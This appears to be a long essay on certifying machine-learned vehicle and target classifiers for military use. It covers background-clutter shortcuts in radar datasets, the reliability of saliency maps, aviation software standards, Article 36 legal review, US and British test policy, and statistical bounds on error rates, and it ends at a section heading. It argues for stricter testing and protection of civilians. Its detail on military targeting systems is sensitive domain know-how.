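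This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, collects many contradictory versions. In some, the network learned to recognize the time of day, and in others the angle of the shadows or the way the film was developed. Branwen found no primary source. The story likely began at a meeting in the 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin heard a talk about a network that detected tanks and suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. According to Branwen, the researchers had assembled their training data in a way that avoided this problem.

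Another often-told example is a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues, who described it in 2016, had trained it badly on purpose to test whether people would notice. Almost all the participants did after seeing explanations of its outputs.

### Background clutter in radar images

Radar provides much better evidence. A synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along its flight path into an image of the ground. Engineers call the echoes from the grass, soil and trees around a vehicle "clutter". The MSTAR collection holds radar images of ten types of vehicle, taken in the 1990s. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal and then classifies images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks get about 99% right.

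*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) traces doubts about such scores to 2004 and 2005, when Schumacher and colleagues showed that several methods did well by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it got over 40% right, where guessing would give 10%. Belloni and colleagues (2021) blanked out parts of the test images for a trained classifier that had scored 98%. Without the clutter it scored 33%, not much better than the 27% it scored without the vehicle. Some of that drop may come from the blanking itself, which makes the images unlike those in training.

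*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the Shapley value to measure how much each region of an image contributes to the classifier's score. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score from adding that region, over every possible order of adding the regions. Suppose the score for the right label is 0 for a blank image, 6 with only the vehicle, 4 with only the clutter and 12 with both. The vehicle adds 6 if added first and 8 if added second, so its value is 7. The clutter adds 4 or 6, so its value is 5, or 42% of the total.

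Li and colleagues calculated these shares for the vehicle, its radar shadow and the clutter in eight networks, each of which classified at least 92% of the MSTAR test images correctly. The clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four networks it was larger than the vehicle's. The network with the best test score also had the largest clutter share. All the scenes are flat grassland, but the contrast between vehicle and clutter varies by vehicle type, and the pattern is similar in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues randomised that contrast, the clutter's share fell, though the larger networks still used the clutter's texture.

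Those results might have been a quirk of one old collection, so Shaya ran the same controls on MSTAR and on ATRNet-STAR, a much larger recent set with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. For each kind of input, Shaya trained a modern network three times from the same starting point and averaged the results. To remove the vehicle, Shaya set a square containing it to zero, which on MSTAR left only a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide. The square was the same size for every vehicle in a collection, so the network could not use its size to identify the vehicle.

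| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The networks in the "vehicle removed" column were trained and tested only on backgrounds. Their scores show that the clutter contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. The results on new scenes are stronger evidence that it does, because the network trained on whole images did worse there than the one trained on vehicles alone. That is hard to explain unless the first network had come to depend on the background.

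More radar data in training did not help. Shaya repeated the controls with SARATR-X, a model that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched the other network on whole images in familiar scenes, but scored 4 to 6 points higher with the vehicle removed. The standard accuracy figure would have hidden this difference. (It also did badly on new scenes.)

Viewing angle can also be a false cue. Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicle types at both a shallow and a steep angle, and on another 10 types at the shallow angle only. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the widest gap, the networks assigned 89.5% of the steep images of those 10 types to one of the other 30. Shaya interprets this to mean that the networks had learned to treat a steep view as a sign of the 30 types.

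Developers can reduce these dependencies once they know about them. The training method in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) cut the clutter's Shapley share in six networks from 24–44% to below 10%. Cropping the images more tightly is simpler, but *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) found that it only weakens the dependence on clutter. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) describes a method that separates vehicles from clutter without anyone outlining the vehicles first.

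### How a saliency map works

All these experiments began with a suspicion about the background. Developers who have no particular suspicion often start with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image to which the classifier's score is most sensitive.

To make the simplest kind, a developer runs an image through the network and notes the raw score for one label, say 2.00 for tank. The next step is to find out how the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. If adding 0.01 to the pixel's value raises the score to 2.03, the sensitivity is 0.03 / 0.01, or 3. Checking every pixel this way would be slow, so the software works backwards through the layers and calculates all the sensitivities at once, much as it does in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels vary. It then ignores the signs and shades each pixel by the result:

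saliency of a pixel = | change in tank score / small change in that pixel |

Other methods modify this procedure. Grad-CAM, for example, combines sensitivities from a late layer into a coarse heatmap, which people can use to find false cues in a target classifier. Heiligers and Huizing used it in 2018 on an MSTAR classifier that was 97.6% accurate and found that the classifier relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types.

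A saliency map can also look convincing and show nothing about the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a useful map should change when a network's weights change, because the weights contain everything the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and compared the maps from before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which removed any real connection between image and label, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

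Plain sensitivity maps and Grad-CAM passed tests of whether an explanation depends on the classifier's weights and training data. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of these methods, reports that two popular alternatives, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, are independent of both. Their maps can resemble the output of an edge detector, which would outline a tank in a picture whatever the classifier was using to identify it.

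The tests also have problems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects and trained networks to label only one, so the object that mattered was known. Guided Backpropagation passed these modified checks, which suggests that the original result depended partly on the task. For ordinary images, nobody knows what the correct map would be. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the original tests to detectors, and a target-recognition system would need such a check for its own network. Lindelauf and Meerveld warn that the explainability of object detectors varies with the model and its training data and often gets worse when the data shift.

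Even a faithful heatmap shows only which parts of an image the classifier is sensitive to. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which a heatmap of the evidence that a dog is a Siberian husky looks almost the same as a heatmap of the evidence that it is a transverse flute. Similarly, a bright patch over a turret could mean that the classifier uses either the turret's shape or a patch of mud that every tank in the training set happened to have there.

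Some developers build the classifier to be easier to interpret. The image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) keeps the influence of each image patch separate when it assigns the label. Its maps of that influence changed a lot when the researchers randomised its weights, as faithful maps should. The design makes it clearer which patches affected the label, but not what in those patches mattered.

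### Concepts and neurons

Concept-based methods are meant to fill that gap. In a well-known method that Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, a developer collects pictures with and without snow and records how one layer of the network responds to each. A simple calculation gives the direction in that layer's numbers that best separates the two sets. The developer then checks whether a small push in this direction raises the score for tank. If it does for 90 tank pictures out of 100, and random sets of pictures give no such result, the network probably uses snow as evidence of a tank. The method can reveal this only if someone thinks to test for snow.

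Other researchers look at neurons, the individual units of a layer. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) tested whether the neurons that respond most to something in the input are the ones responsible for its effect on the output. The model tested was trained to reconstruct radar images, not to classify targets. The researchers gave it clean versions of artificial scenes and versions with speckle, the grainy noise that arises when echoes from many small reflectors interfere. They then copied the values of selected neurons from the clean run into the noisy one.

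Singh and Krishna found 38 neurons that responded specifically to speckle. Resetting 36 of them to their clean values made the reconstruction slightly worse. Resetting a different group of 64, about 2% of the neurons in the first layer they examined, undid 44% of the damage from speckle. Almost all of that gain remained when they held the speckle neurons at their noisy values. They had picked the 64 by estimating each neuron's effect on the result. This must be the better approach for a target classifier too, because a neuron that responds strongly to gun barrels may have little influence on whether the network classifies an image as a tank.

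The same 64 neurons gave no clear benefit when Singh and Krishna switched to classifying land cover. In a similar model trained on ordinary photographs, the most effective layer was the third rather than the first. Since findings differ this much between two image models, results from language models, the focus of much interpretability research, may not apply to a target classifier. For image classifiers, researchers can now measure how much a region matters and sometimes show that a group of neurons has a causal effect. None of these methods fully explains how a large network recognises a vehicle.

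### Who needs the explanation

Wood argues that militaries overrate explanations. If a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody is there to read an explanation during the attack. An explanation written in advance would have to cover every angle, temperature and lighting condition the weapon might meet, so it would be either unmanageably long or incomplete. When a person supervises the weapon, a rushed operator may mistake a flawed explanation for a justification, though how operators respond in practice needs to be tested by experiment. Wood also fears that officials will treat explainability as a formality and let people with only general training run systems they barely know.

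Wood would prefer each system to work with a dedicated handler, as an assault dog does. Wood also accepts that explanations help engineers develop a system and find out what went wrong.

The radar results show a weakness in the dog analogy. A handler who worked with a classifier in one region for a year would see it identify many vehicles correctly and would come to trust it. If the classifier was relying on the local background, that experience would be a poor guide to how well it would work in another region. Unlike a dog, a classifier can also change overnight, in every unit that uses it, when it is updated.

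Lindelauf and Meerveld want armed forces to understand what is "under the hood" before they rely on it, and not to rush for fear of falling behind rivals. Much of their argument concerns access and expertise, so it addresses secrecy and ignorance more than opacity in principle. They do not specify what kind of explanation a commander needs, or give an example of one that prevented a failure. But their advice suits certifiers, who work before the system is used, with time to investigate and engineers available. Wood agrees that explanations have value under those conditions. Wood's objections to requiring explanations from a weapon in combat mostly do not apply to requiring that inspectors be able to examine its internal workings.

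### What an explanation could settle for a certifier

Explanation tools are most useful to a certifier for checking whether a classifier depends on a particular cue. To check for dependence on background clutter, the authority can demand Shaya's controls, which take only two extra training runs, and clutter shares for the network that the vendor will deliver. A bad result would give the authority grounds to refuse the certificate, order retraining on more varied scenes, or restrict use to similar terrain. The same tools can help diagnose a particular mistake or check whether an updated version still relies on the vehicle.

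Finding no false cues is weaker evidence than finding one, because the classifier may rely on a cue that nobody has thought of. Clutter, weather and viewing angle are easy to test for now that people know about them. But suppose every enemy tank in the training set carried the same unit marking. Removing the background would not expose the classifier's reliance on the marking, because the marking is on the vehicle, and a saliency map would show a reassuring bright spot on the tank.

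An explanation does not provide an error rate either. A classifier could rely entirely on turrets and gun barrels, as its makers intended, and still miss one tank in five when there is dust in the air, which only tests in dust would reveal. An explanation also cannot determine the tank's legal status or its crew's intent.

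## What existing certification rules ask for and where learned models do not fit

After checking whether a classifier relies on the background, a certifier still needs a rule for deciding whether the result is good enough. Three sets of rules can apply to a targeting classifier. Different officials apply them, and approval under one does not count towards the others.

### Three approvals

An airworthiness authority decides whether a piece of equipment makes an aircraft unsafe to fly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does this for civil aircraft. Its rules exclude military aircraft, so national authorities decide about those (*Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, a 2025 conference paper by Airbus engineers de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart). Equipment that doesn't fly goes through a similar process called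 system safety. Programme staff list what could go wrong and how badly, and a designated official accepts or rejects the remaining risk.

Operational testers give the system to ordinary crews in conditions as close to combat as they can arrange, and report whether the crews can do their job with it. Legal reviewers ask whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances.

| Approval | Who gives it | Main evidence | What a refusal means |
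|---|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness or system safety | A military airworthiness authority, or the official who accepts the safety risk | Hazard analysis, development records, ground and flight tests | The equipment may not fly, or only within limits |
| Operational test and evaluation | Testers report, and procurement officials or commanders decide | Trials with ordinary crews in realistic conditions | Officials can demand fixes, delay the system or field it anyway |
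| Legal review | Government lawyers, alone or in a committee | Technical description, test results, intended use | The state may not use it, or only under stated conditions |

A bad result is least binding in operational testing. In the United States, a major weapons programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until it has completed this testing. The Pentagon's test director must approve the test plan beforehand and then report to defence leaders and Congress on whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. But they can still buy the system if the report is damning. A classifier that a vendor updates every few weeks may also fall outside the rules for major programmes.

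### From requirement to code under DO-178C

EASA and its US counterpart, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), both accept DO-178C, published in 2011, as the standard for airborne software. Military authorities often adapt such civil standards. DO-178C requires more work for software whose failure could do more harm to the aircraft and the people in it.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Code that tests must exercise |
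|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

Suppose a requirement reads "if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up, sound the horn". A programmer writes one line of code that checks the height and the gear, and testers try it at 499 and 501 feet, with the gear up and down. A reviewer can trace the requirement to the line and its tests, and can trace each line back to the requirement that called for it. If another line silences the horn at high speed, the reviewer will find no requirement for it and will have it removed. If the tests never ran that line, the coverage figures will show that too.

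Suppose the requirement is "label tanks as tanks". Engineers can still write ordinary requirements for image size or output format. But the code that a reviewer can read only multiplies and adds. Engineers can't break "tank" down into smaller requirements and point to the weights that implement each one, because the same weights also help to recognise trucks.

Coverage also stops being informative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from two helicopter makers and an avionics company, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test case, even a picture of an empty field, can therefore achieve 100% coverage.

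The backward check, which is meant to find functions that nobody asked for, may be the bigger loss. A network that recognises a tank partly by the grass around it has such a function, but a reviewer has no line of code to question, so developers have to look for it with experiments like the radar ones.

At Level D much of this problem disappears, because the standard doesn't require developers to trace detailed requirements into the code or to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. They mainly have to show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements. This is one reason early applications of learned software have aimed for Level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore the suggestions. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that the network complies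 with the rules.

That precedent offers limited support for certifying a target classifier. Collins used the network in place of a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers could presumably calculate the right altitude for as many test cases as they liked, but nobody has an algorithm that gives the right label for any given picture of a vehicle.

### The W-shaped process

In two projects between 2019 and 2021, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software, worked out a replacement for the missing links. EASA calls it learning assurance. Roughly, developers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the trained model performs well enough on new data. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and up again through tests. The new process adds a second V for the learning, making a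 W.

In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) define a process in which developers start with the requirements for the learned part, including its conditions of use, and then collect, label and divide the data to match. If the classifier has to work at dusk, for instance, developers must be able to show that the data include enough pictures taken at dusk. Data requirements thus serve some of the purposes that detailed software requirements serve under DO-178C.

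Before training, the developers write down how they will measure success, which network designs they will try and how they will choose between them. They train the candidates, compare them on validation data, pick one and only then evaluate it on a separate test set. Cima and colleagues warn that trying several models on the test set can invalidate any guarantee based on the test results. If a team tries fifty networks and keeps the one with the best test score, part of that score is probably luck.

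The second V starts with moving the chosen model from the computers that trained it to the much smaller one on the aircraft. Engineers may round the weights to save memory. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.55, rounding that lowered a tank's score from 0.56 to 0.54 would make the system miss a tank that the tested network had found. Developers therefore have to check accuracy again on the final hardware, along with speed and memory use. The second V also includes an independent check that the data met the requirements and that the developers used the data correctly, before the usual tests of the whole system.

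EASA's guidance says developers should give a measurable bound on how much worse a model could perform on new data, and should provide technical explanations for engineers and certifiers and simpler ones for operators. Where nobody can fully understand a model's internal logic, the guidance calls for extra safety measures to deal with the remaining risk, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. So under EASA's approach, an opaque classifier needs more evidence but isn't automatically refused.

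This seems reasonable to me as engineering, but the new chain of evidence is weaker than the old one.

Two networks that start from different random weights can learn from the same data, pass every certification step and still classify a particular truck differently. The records show that the developers worked carefully, and the tests show how each network did on the test images, but neither kind of evidence shows which features a network uses.

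### Where the civil rules stand

ED-324, numbered ARP6983 in the United States, is the standard that would turn the W-shaped process into an agreed method. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has worked on AI in aviation since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened a draft for comment in August 2025, and slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information and use cases to follow in June 2027.

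According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only Levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA says it won't accept learned components at Levels A and B at first. For now, both the committee and EASA cover only models that learn from labelled examples before delivery and don't change in use, which includes most target classifiers.

The FAA thinks the committee's draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on the model they deliver. It wants evidence about the delivered model, such as its expected error, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs. A military buyer needs both kinds of evidence, because development records can show that nobody collected any pictures of desert, and tests of the delivered model can show that it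 relies on the grass in the pictures.

EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue of its technical guidance for ten weeks of comments. The proposal extends the guidance to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, and to systems with greater autonomy. In September the agency was still working out how to apply its framework to particular areas of aviation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

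None of this would bind a military authority. Capdevila Llompart (2023), in *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, found that military rule-making lagged behind the civil effort. The European Defence Agency has since published a white paper on trustworthy military AI and maintains common airworthiness criteria, but de Cacqueray and colleagues think new military standards may still be needed.

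### Airbus's target recogniser

De Cacqueray and colleagues worked through the first half of the W for two hypothetical military systems. One finds a receiving aircraft in a tanker's camera images so that the tanker can refuel it. The other, a target recogniser on a surveillance drone, draws labelled boxes around vehicles, buildings and weapons in infrared images and passes them to a human operator.

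They put the refuelling system, which finds friendly F-15s and F-16s, at Level D and the target recogniser at Level E, the level for software whose failure has no effect on safety. The refuelling system would therefore get more scrutiny than the target recogniser.

Aviation safety engineers ask whether a failure would endanger the flight. If the target recogniser labels a bus as a missile launcher, the drone keeps flying. The people on the bus are in danger only if somebody acts on the label, and in the Airbus example a human operator makes that decision. De Cacqueray and colleagues still recommend the learning assurance process for such systems, mainly so that they work well on missions. Their safety requirement is that the recogniser "shall not cause safety repercussions".

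The US military's general safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, offers a better starting point. It counts unintentional deaths and injuries as mishaps, whether or not the people harmed were on board. It also requires more rigorous software work when the possible mishap is more severe or the software has more control. A classifier that triggers a weapon would need more rigorous work than one that only informs an operator, but the second would not automatically be exempt.

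The Airbus example has unusually concrete data requirements. There are seven possible combinations of vehicles, infrastructure and weapons, such as vehicles alone or vehicles with weapons, and each makes up 12% of the images in each main dataset. The remaining 16% contain no target. Day, night and the transition between them make up a third of the images each, and five environments make up 20% each. Decoys appear in 10% of the images, and in 40% of the images in a separate robustness test.

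An outsider can check requirements this explicit. The system requirements require the recogniser to work in desert, mountains, cities, coasts and forests, but the data requirements list snow, forest, sea, mountains and cities, leaving out desert. These requirements are only illustrative, so the omission did no harm, but in a real project it could lead to a classifier being used in desert with no desert in its data. A reviewer could catch the mistake by comparing the two lists, without understanding the model's weights.

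A more serious gap for target identification is that none of the example requirements mentions civilian vehicles. A dataset could meet the 16% quota with pictures of empty fields, and the developers would then never learn how often the recogniser labels a civilian lorry as a military truck.

De Cacqueray and colleagues also identify problems that better documentation won't solve. A military customer may keep details of its missions secret from the developer, who then has to guess the conditions of use and may lack real images of them. Enemies use decoys and infrared jammers, and change their methods. The engineers suggest involving the customer in training, generating synthetic images and updating the model often. But each update may need a new certification, and the draft standard assumes a slower pace of updates than might be needed in a war.

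The example stops well short of certification. De Cacqueray and colleagues left the minimum accuracy as a placeholder and did not work through the second half of the W, in which engineers would move the model to the drone's computer and test it there.

### A vehicle detector at Level D

Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, describe Air Sight, a system meant to label military and civilian vehicles for the crews of reconnaissance aircraft. They built it by further training YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on a public set of pictures of military vehicles. They assigned Air Sight to Level D, while acknowledging that its output may influence tactical decisions.

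Their method combines automatic checks with human reviews. Each activity gets a score out of 100, and a weighted average gives the final score.

| Process | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 0.30 | 23.5 |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 0.35 | 31.5 |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 0.20 | 10.5 |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 0.15 | 9.2 |
| Total | | | 74.7 |

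The researchers count 74.7 as "moderate assurance" on their scale and conclude that Air Sight meets the criteria for Level D. They produced the scores themselves and report no approval by an aviation authority.

Averaging scores is a poor method for certification because high scores in some areas can offset a failure in another. Quality assurance scored 52.5, and any score below 60 is rated insufficient. Even if it had scored zero, the total would have been 64.2, which counts as "limited assurance". Under DO-178C, a developer must meet every applicable objective and can't make up for missing one by doing well on another.

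The low scores were also in areas that would matter in a war. Users had trouble interpreting the system's decisions in complex, fast-changing situations. Monitoring found vehicles and conditions that were not represented in the training data, and some of the data lacked records of lighting or weather. There was no structured process for updating the model after certification.

Sridhar and colleagues tested robustness by adding random noise to the validation images. With the noise, precision was 79%, so about one in five of the detector's labels was wrong. Recall was 75%, so it missed a quarter of the objects. The researchers call the loss from noise minimal but don't give precision and recall for clean images. They did not test the detector against an enemy trying to fool it. The two figures also don't distinguish between confusing one tank with another and labelling a civilian car as a tank.

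The plan for later changes has similar weaknesses. Air Sight would need recertification if its accuracy fell below a set threshold, if its mission or the way it handles uncertain cases changed, or if the data distribution or the model's architecture changed by more than 30%. Otherwise it would need only periodic checks. A check against a single percentage is easy to automate, but a small change in the data can matter a lot, such as when refugees start driving on a road that only soldiers used before.

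Sridhar and colleagues have shown that a team can organise and partly automate much of the evidence for a vehicle detector. They have not certified how often the detector labels civilian vehicles as military ones in the place where a targeting officer plans to use it, which is what the officer would most want to know.

### Legal review of weapons and decision aids

Airworthiness rules largely don't cover the people a classifier might help to kill, so much depends on legal review. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) sets out what the treaty requires. The duty to review starts when a state begins to study a new weapon, means or method of warfare, and continues through development, purchase and adoption. Early reviews can be light. A state that buys a weapon has to do its own review and can't rely on the seller's assurances or another state's findings.

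Article 36 doesn't prescribe who does the review. The reviewer can be a standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser, although Buchan doubts that commanders in the field would have the expertise to review complex AI. Reviewers have to understand how the developers trained the system and what the test results mean, but they don't have to be engineers. They then check the system against all the international law that binds their state, including human rights law.

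A classifier that labels thousands of varied vehicles correctly isn't just lucky, so Buchan goes too far in arguing that a good test record may be "more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain it technically. But the reviewer still has reason to worry about conditions the tests left out. Buchan puts the burden on the technical experts to show that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may limit it to defensive use or stable surroundings, or require direct human control. If these restrictions aren't enough, the state can't field the system.

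One of Buchan's examples is an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewer could approve it with a checklist for commanders on when to use it. The checklist resembles the conditions of use on a technical certificate, and the two should agree.

A decision aid can also need a review because, although it isn't a weapon, it may be a "means" of warfare, a term that covers equipment with a direct effect on a force's ability to attack. Buchan applies this test to Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that suggest people and buildings as targets, and concludes that both require review even though humans make the final decisions. Software that only maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate does not need one. By this test, a classifier that marks vehicles for a targeting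 team needs a review.

The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems as a matter of policy, but does not review means of warfare more generally. Its reviews would cover a classifier inside a missile's seeker as an integral part of the weapon, but might not cover the same classifier running on an analyst's computer.

Buchan thinks a modified system needs a new review if the change is material. Changing software from defending a network to attacking an enemy network is material, but making a drone lighter to save fuel isn't. On this view, states don't have to review AI systems continuously, though Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. British policy is to review a system again after any change in its use or capability.

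Adding a label such as "pickup with a mounted gun" to a classifier looks like a material change, as does connecting the classifier to a weapon. Ordinary retraining is harder to judge. Adding a thousand pictures of snow may make the classifier worse at recognising ambulances, even though its purpose hasn't changed. Nobody can tell from the size of the update whether this has happened. The sensible procedure is to repeat the tests after every retraining and send the results to the lawyers, who can then decide whether to reopen the review.

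This system depends heavily on good faith. States usually keep their reviews secret. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but according to a 2019 article cited by Buchan, fewer than 20 countries were known to carry out reviews.

### American and British test policy

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which the president ordered officials to update in June 2026, sets fairly demanding test rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses practical countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from an operator. Developers must retest it after software changes to check that its safety features still work, and also when machine learning changes how it operates.

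The directive also calls for technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. A programme could satisfy a modest reading of this requirement with data records, tests for false cues and an account of the classifier's known failures. No large network would satisfy a stricter reading that required someone to explain how its weights recognise a tank.

A Pentagon manual from December 2024, DoDM 5000.101, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It applies throughout a system's life and requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for their use of AI. Policies this broad can't sensibly set one accuracy figure for both logistics software and missile seekers, so each programme has to choose and defend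 its own.

The rules are weakest for decision aids. On the narrowest reading, a classifier that only displays labels could be Level E software, and could fall outside both Directive 3000.09 and American legal review because it isn't a weapon. These exclusions make some sense because a person checks the labels, but then someone should have to show that the person can catch the classifier's mistakes.

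### What a certificate would have to contain

In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) lists questions that an authority should ask about any AI system, such as what it is for, what it should not be used for and who remains responsible. Adapted to a classifier that labels vehicles in drone video, and combined with the lessons of the two military examples, they suggest that a useful certificate would contain the following:

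1. The function, in one sentence, and the uses it excludes. For example, the classifier may mark six types of vehicle for an analyst, but may not trigger a weapon or serve as evidence of legal status or intent.
2. The exact version of the weights and software, the alert threshold, and the camera and processor for which the approval holds.
3. The conditions of use, including terrain, season, light, viewing angle, altitude, expected countermeasures and the civilian traffic in the area.
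4. A hazard analysis that counts people on the ground, and traces what happens after a false alarm and after a missed target.
5. A record of where the images came from, who labelled them and how the developers kept the test images separate. It should list known gaps and show that the data include civilian vehicles that look like the targets.
6. Error rates for each vehicle type and each important condition, measured on the final hardware. The false alarm rate for civilian vehicles needs its own line, with the number of test cases behind it, since a small sample can hide a high rate.
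7. The results of tests for false cues, such as the background and the viewing angle, and of trials against decoys and camouflage.
8. What the system does with an object or a scene unlike its training data, and how it warns the operator.
9. The operator's job, including the training required, the time available for each check and the other sources that the operator must consult. Trials with real operators should show that this is feasible.
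10. The conditions from the legal review, written as instructions that a commander can follow.
11. A plan for monitoring errors in use, with the events that suspend the certificate. Any retraining should require new tests before the updated model goes to units, and a way back to the old version.
12. An expiry date, and the names of the officials who accepted the remaining risk.

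## What testing can establish about error rates

A classifier that makes no mistakes in a test may still make some in use. The size of the test limits how low an error rate anyone can claim, and a certifier can calculate that limit without knowing how the classifier works.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose testers show a classifier n civilian lorries and it labels none of them as a military truck. If its true false alarm rate is p, it has a chance of 1 − p of getting any one lorry right, and a chance of (1 − p)^n of getting all of them right. The testers want the highest p that would still produce a clean result one time in twenty:

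(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. If the true rate were above 3/n, a test of n cases would produce no errors less than 5% of the time, so the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, when n is above 30.

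So 3,000 clean trials support a claim of 0.1%, and a claim of one in a million needs about three million. Mistakes raise the bound:

| Mistakes in n trials | Upper bound on the error rate | Bound for 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.16% |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 0.26% |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 0.57% |

For very small tests, the exact calculation gives slightly smaller upper bounds on the error rate. Parrish and colleagues' best network got 29 of 32 pictures of armoured vehicles right, which is compatible with a true error rate as high as 22%.

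The true rate may also be far below the bound, and a certifier may have reasons beyond the test results to expect that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that statisticians should use such prior information openly when they have seen no failures. But the conclusion can then depend almost entirely on the prior information. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if someone with no prior belief sees software run for t hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next t hours. To conclude from a thousand hours of failure-free testing that the software will probably run for a million hours without failing, a certifier would essentially have to believe it before testing began.

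### Frames and flights

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and video frames usually aren't. A drone that films one lorry for 100 frames records the same paintwork, road and light each time, so a classifier that gets the first frame right will probably get the other 99 right too.

Suppose the 3,000 trials are frames from 30 flights, with 100 frames from each. If the frames from a flight are always all right or all wrong, the testers have really run 30 trials, and the bound is about 3/30, or 10%. That is a hundred times weaker than the 0.1% they might have claimed. Most real cases fall somewhere in between, and statisticians estimate the number of independent trials with this formula:

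effective trials = total frames / (1 + (frames per flight − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between errors on frames from the same flight.

| r | Effective trials | Bound after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

Even a modest correlation, r, makes the effective sample size much smaller than the number of pictures. A test with no errors also provides no way to estimate r, so a cautious certifier will count each flight, rather than each picture, as one trial. Even a count of 30 may be too high if all 30 flights passed over the same five lorries on the same range. Flipping or rotating the pictures helps in training but adds no independent trials.

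### Look-alikes, weather and viewing angles

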